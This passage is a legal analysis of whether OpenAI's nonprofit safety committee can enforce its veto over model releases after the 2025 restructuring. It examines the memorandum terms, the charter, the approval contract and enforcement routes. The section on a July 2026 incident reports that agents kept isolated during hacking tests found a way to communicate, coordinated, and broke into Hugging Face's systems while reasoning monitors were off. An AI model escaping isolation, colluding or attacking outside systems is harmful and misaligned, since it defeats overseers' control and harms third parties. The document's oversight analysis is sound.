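The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., now called the OpenAI Foundation, began in December 2015 as a Delaware non-stock corporation, according to the founding certificate in a charity registration by OpenAI (2017). A non-stock corporation has no shares, but section 141 of the DGCL still governs its board and committees unless its charter provides otherwise. Until October 2025, the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business through a limited liability company, so its board had authority over everyone who might launch a model.

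On 15 September 2024, the nonprofit's directors set out the committee's authority in a unanimous written consent, a board resolution passed without a meeting. OpenAI has not published the consent, but the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) quotes part of it. The committee's tasks included "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and its affiliates when they develop and deploy models. That phrase describes supervision and does not mention a veto. OpenAI's announcement the same month was more specific and gave the committee, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a launch.

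The announcement did not make clear whether the committee could delay a model alone or needed the other directors to agree. In either case, although the committee was validly created, a majority of OpenAI's board in 2024 could probably have ended its veto at one meeting. A board can normally withdraw what it has delegated by resolution, and repeal does not require every director's agreement just because every director signed the consent.

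### The terms of October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. After the two attorneys general pressed for changes, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. OpenAI formed the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, on 28 October 2025 with a 30-page charter, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*.

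The nonprofit had signed the memorandum with California the day before. These are the terms that matter most for a release.

| Paragraph | Term |
|---|---|
| 2 | While the nonprofit holds the PBC's Class N stock, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them |
| 7 | The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of action, such as changing its mission, selling the company or creating new stock that votes on directors |
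| 8 | The PBC's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues |
| 9 | The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC gives it "an effective approval right" over PBC actions relating to safety and security |
| 10 | The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend every PBC board and committee meeting |
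| 11 | The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, and the nonprofit must give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority |

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

Delaware's terms are nearly the same as California's. California has a signed agreement that names a court for disputes and that neither side can end alone. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, instead issued a Statement of No Objection conditioned on OpenAI's commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the committee as a "critical decision maker" and gives it the same power to halt releases. OpenAI must also warn Jennings of significant changes in corporate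 governance, which may cover more than California's "material changes" to the committee's authority. Her office's financial adviser on the deal was Moelis & Company, the investment bank whose stockholder agreement was then before the Delaware Supreme Court.

### What the PBC can and cannot undo

The committee is outside the PBC, so the PBC's directors cannot dissolve it, replace its members or rewrite its mandate, just as the four directors in the example company could not dissolve the Safety Trust. In that respect, the restructuring strengthened the veto. The committee used to be part of the board that ran the business, and it now belongs to a separate corporation that appoints the business's board.

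The PBC's other stockholders cannot easily remove the veto either. According to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and campaigners who opposed the original plan, the PBC's charter lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit held 26% of the equity, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If votes follow those stakes, reaching two-thirds without the nonprofit would require Microsoft and most of the other holders to agree. Even then, only the nonprofit could fill the empty seats, so the other stockholders could not replace directors who respected the committee with ones who would defy it.

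Under paragraph 7, the PBC also cannot amend its charter or bylaws, "by way of merger or otherwise," in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder without the nonprofit's approval. Similar wording preserved the preferred stockholders' vote in *Avatex*. The same paragraph requires the nonprofit's approval for new stock that can vote on directors, except for a class used in acquisitions, so the PBC could not simply sell a new investor enough votes to take over its board.

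All these protections belong to the nonprofit, though, not the committee, and they last only while the nonprofit holds the Class N stock. Under paragraph 2, the nonprofit's board decides whether to give up that stock.

### The contract behind the approval right

Class N stock gives the nonprofit power over who runs the PBC, but the list in paragraph 7 does not include model releases. The veto over releases therefore depends on the contract promised in paragraph 9.

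The contract appears to fit section 122(18) of the DGCL, which lets a corporation promise a stockholder not to act without someone's consent. The nonprofit is a stockholder, and its committee can plausibly be the body that consents. But the section also requires the nonprofit to have signed as a stockholder and the PBC to have received something in return, and whether either condition was met is not public. If the contract fell outside the section, a challenger could argue under *Abercrombie* that it takes too much power from the PBC's board. An approval right over every action relating to safety and security covers much of an AI developer's business, including much that happens before a release.

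The contract becomes harder to challenge over time. If the nonprofit and the PBC signed it at the restructuring, the three years that *Moelis* normally allows for a facial challenge end in late October 2028.

The right that the contract grants is less clear. The phrase "effective approval right" could mean that the PBC must have the committee's written consent before each release, or only that the committee can block a release by demanding safeguards. Under Paragraph 9, the right is to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", when the committee acted "along with the full board". If the contract copied that arrangement, the nonprofit's full board might be able to approve a model the committee had refused.

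Press accounts tend to be more definite. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, described the committee as having the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, which it had launched the week before. That may be right, but the memorandum does not use those words.

The scope of "safety and security" is also unsettled. If the committee refused a model because people may become emotionally dependent on it, the PBC could reply that this is a question of product design. The committee would have a good answer in paragraph 8, under which safety and security issues include all of the committee's own actions and decisions. But paragraph 8 concerns what directors may consider, and the contract might define the approval right more narrowly.

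### A charter clause about directors' reasons

Paragraph 8 describes an unusual use of section 141(a). The PBC's charter leaves safety decisions with the board but requires the directors to consider only the mission when making them, not stockholders' returns or anything else. *Not For Private Gain* cites Article III of the charter for this rule. Any amendment to that article needs the nonprofit's approval, so the PBC's board and its other stockholders could not delete the rule by themselves.

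The clause does not create a veto, because if the nonprofit had no committee, the PBC's directors could still release any model they honestly thought was good for the mission. Its main legal value is to weaken the directors' excuse for breaking the contract. In the example company, the four directors could argue, citing *Omnicare*, that their duties required a release because the company needed the revenue. OpenAI's directors cannot rely on revenue in a safety decision, so they would have to argue that the mission itself favoured the launch, perhaps because the new model fixed a dangerous fault or because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. Directors who want to release a model can often find such an argument, and a court would be reluctant to second-guess one made in good faith.

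A stockholder might also challenge the clause because, on safety issues, it excludes stockholders' financial interests, which section 365(a) of the DGCL requires a PBC's directors to balance with other interests. The stockholder could argue that a charter cannot remove a duty that the statute imposes on every PBC. OpenAI would reply that section 141(a) lets a charter change how a board manages the company, and that its directors still balance those interests across the business as a whole. No court has decided the point. The approval contract does not depend on the clause, so the committee could keep its veto even if the stockholder won.

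### How the nonprofit could weaken its own committee

The nonprofit's board had eleven members in autumn 2026, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published about a year after the deal. Nine of them also sat on the PBC's board. The exceptions were Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Under the DGCL's default rules, the nine could narrow the committee's mandate on their own, since that would take only six votes at a full meeting. The nonprofit's charter or bylaws may require more.

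The memorandum gives California some protection against this, but paragraph 11 is ambiguous. It first states that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, which reads like a promise. It then requires advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, which implies that the nonprofit can make them. A court might reconcile the two sentences by letting the nonprofit adjust the power but not abolish it. The nonprofit does not need the attorney general's consent to make an adjustment.

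Paragraph 11 also doesn't specify how much notice the nonprofit must give of a change to the committee, so as written, a day might be enough. Paragraph 19, by contrast, requires the nonprofit to give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a material reduction in the Class N rights.

The directors might not need to change the committee's authority, because they could change its members. Paragraph 10 bars only the committee's chair from sitting on the PBC's board, and it does not guarantee that Kolter stays chair after the day the restructuring closed. The board could therefore have a chair who sits only on the nonprofit's board and fill the other seats with directors who sit on both boards. The notice requirement in paragraph 11 covers changes to the committee's authority but does not clearly cover changes to its membership, though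 Delaware's wider notice requirement might.

The same nine people could also amend the contract, because they are a majority of one party's board and apparently all of the other's. California must receive a copy of any material amendment "promptly", which could be after the amendment takes effect.

Directors can legally use these routes only if they act for the right reasons. As nonprofit directors, they owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public, so weakening the committee to protect the PBC's sales would be disloyal. If they believed in good faith that the committee was obstructing the mission, they would have a strong defence. These motives are hard to tell apart when the same people have just heard at a PBC board meeting what a delay would cost.

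The committee belongs to the nonprofit, which also has financial interests of its own. Besides its 26% stake, the nonprofit has a warrant that pays out if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* warned that this could favour speed over caution and bias the committee's decisions.

### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted the testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance with the restructuring terms. Kolter told the court that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, it had delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

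Sworn testimony about actual delays is better evidence than a published policy, and the review rated OpenAI compliant on the power to halt releases. But the testimony doesn't show what happens in the hardest case, when management refuses. By Kolter's account the committee requested delays, and management agreed, much as Unilever gave way to Ben & Jerry's board for two decades before their dispute over the West Bank. The review had few details of when the committee made the requests or why. If both came before October 2025, they show how the old board committee worked but are little evidence of how the contract with the PBC works.

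The size of the delays matters too. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compared the corporate structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three companies ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. A three-day delay for one more test would not count against that conclusion, but one that lost OpenAI a large contract would. The cancelled October release of GPT-6.1 Astra does not settle the matter either, because OpenAI's public explanation did not identify who made the decision.

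### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This happened while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, before any release, so a committee that could only block releases could not have used that power to prevent it.

According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

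On paper, the committee had the power to stop the tests. Its mandate covers the development of models as well as their deployment, and paragraph 11 lets it require safeguards "up to and including" a halt to releases, which is a stronger measure than suspending one test. But the committee could act only if somebody told it what was happening, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. In early September, Сизов noted that Kolter had made no public comment on the recent incidents.

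Under paragraph 10 of the memorandum, Kolter receives everything that the PBC's board regularly receives, along with anything else it gets about safety. The paragraph does not entitle him to hear about a problem that managers have not reported to that board. Paragraph 13 gives the nonprofit a stronger right by requiring the PBC to provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The September review found no public sign that the nonprofit had used this right to hire anyone for the committee, whose members are all part-time directors.

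A committee without staff depends on the company's own safety researchers. After OpenAI dismissed three of them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they wrote to the committee because they regarded it as one of the bodies responsible for safety oversight. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, but it gives only their side. Critics also point to the reported break-up of the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

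The review said the incident cast doubt on whether the PBC was putting the mission first on safety, and rated it "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 8. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because careless testing does not prove that directors weighed profits or knew about the tests. The incident does show that refusing releases does not protect anyone from a model that causes harm during development, so a drafter has good reason to cover internal use.

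### Changes since the September review

When the review appeared, OpenAI had not chosen the second nonprofit-only director that paragraph 14 required by late October 2026. Christiano became that director on 9 September. He also joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

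His appointment gives the committee another member with technical knowledge and no seat on the PBC's board. It barely changes the balance of votes on the nonprofit's board, where he and Kolter have two votes out of eleven. The *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum. That is fair as a description of the number of independent seats, though the memorandum would have allowed a more convenient choice for OpenAI than a critic of the industry's safety record. He could, for instance, make a refusal much more damaging to OpenAI by resigning over it.

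The same critics listed business ties that could influence the directors who serve on both boards. One is a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which chief executive Sam Altman and fellow director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. If the board overruled the committee and somebody sued, a judge might review the decision more strictly because of such ties. The ties do not show that anyone has put business interests ahead of safety.

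OpenAI may also sell shares to the public. It confidentially submitted a draft registration statement in June 2026 but had not decided when to hold an offering (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). An offering would not by itself end the contract or the Class N rights. But underwriters and new investors may ask for changes to them beforehand, and the nonprofit's board would decide whether to agree.

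### If the PBC released the model anyway

Suppose the committee halts a model ten days before its launch, and the PBC's managers announce that they will release it on schedule.

The fastest response, which would not need a court, would be for the nonprofit to replace the PBC's directors. According to OpenAI, it can do this "at any time". If the PBC's board has nine members, replacing five would create a new majority, which could order the managers to stop and dismiss any who refused. But the nonprofit's board would have to vote for this, and at least four of the directors who serve on both boards would have to side with Kolter and Christiano. If those four sided with the committee, they would probably have stopped the launch at the PBC already. The power to replace directors is therefore much more useful against managers who defy the PBC's board than against a board that has decided to launch.

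The nonprofit could also sue the PBC under the contract and ask for a restraining order, but its board would normally have to authorise the suit. If the contract or the 2024 consent lets the committee sue in the nonprofit's name, the committee could do so without asking the full board. If neither does, its members could be in the same position as Ben & Jerry's independent directors, who had rights over the brand but no right to sue for the company. If the committee did sue, it would have a good argument against any attempt by the full board to withdraw the case. In *WeWork*, the court looked closely at a similar attempt because most of the directors were the defendant's appointees, and here nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors would also sit on the defendant's board.

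Kolter and Christiano are in a weaker position as individuals. *Sinchareonkul* suggests that a director can sue to protect her own powers, but they hold theirs as directors of the nonprofit. They could use the case against colleagues who shut the committee out of a decision. They would struggle to use it against the PBC, which ships the model, because they are not on its board.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the most credible outside enforcers. Both made their decision not to object depend on the conditions being met, and both reserved the right to go to court, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. California can take disputes under the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The example company's trust, by contrast, had no obvious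 beneficiary who could sue.

But the PBC did not sign the memorandum. California's clearest claim would be against the nonprofit, for failing to use its powers, and the court might then order the nonprofit to enforce its contract. That would be an indirect way to stop a launch that is ten days away. The memorandum does not require anyone to tell the attorney general that the PBC has ignored a refusal, and the regular meetings with senior PBC staff are quarterly. In practice, a committee member would have to call the attorney general's office. If the contract was already on file there, as paragraph 9 requires, the attorney general could then act quickly, and a public threat to sue might be enough to make the PBC wait.

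The PBC's other stockholders could argue that its directors had broken the charter by putting revenue before the mission. But Microsoft or an employee with shares has little reason to do so, because a successful launch would make their shares more valuable. Users of the model could not sue under the charter or the contract.

### The documents that would change the answer

The PBC's charter is on file with the state, and a court would apply its exact words rather than the memorandum's description of them. The nonprofit's charter is also public, but OpenAI has not published the contract, the 2024 consent or the Support and Services Agreement.

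| Document | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Contract between the nonprofit and the PBC | Whether the PBC needs consent before every release, whether the full nonprofit board can give it, who can sue, and how the contract can end |
| Written consent of 15 September 2024 | Whether the committee can refuse a release alone, and whether it can hire lawyers or go to court |
| The nonprofit's current charter and bylaws | Whether a simple majority of its directors can narrow the mandate or replace members |
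| Support and Services Agreement | Whether the committee can get its own staff and direct access to test results |

Whether the veto can be enforced depends most on the contract. The veto would be strong against the PBC if the contract required the committee's written approval for each release, stipulated irreparable harm and let the committee sue in the nonprofit's name. It would be much weaker if the contract only required the PBC to respect the nonprofit's existing practice, or if the PBC could end the contract on short notice. Even under the stronger contract, the nonprofit's board could weaken its committee unless the nonprofit's charter prevents that.

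Some of this may become public. The memorandum requires the PBC to report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include the contract's wording in that report and explain when the committee had delayed models, but the memorandum doesn't require that much detail. A stock market listing would probably reveal more, because US securities rules generally require a company to file important contracts it has made with major stockholders, and this contract is with the stockholder that appoints the whole board.
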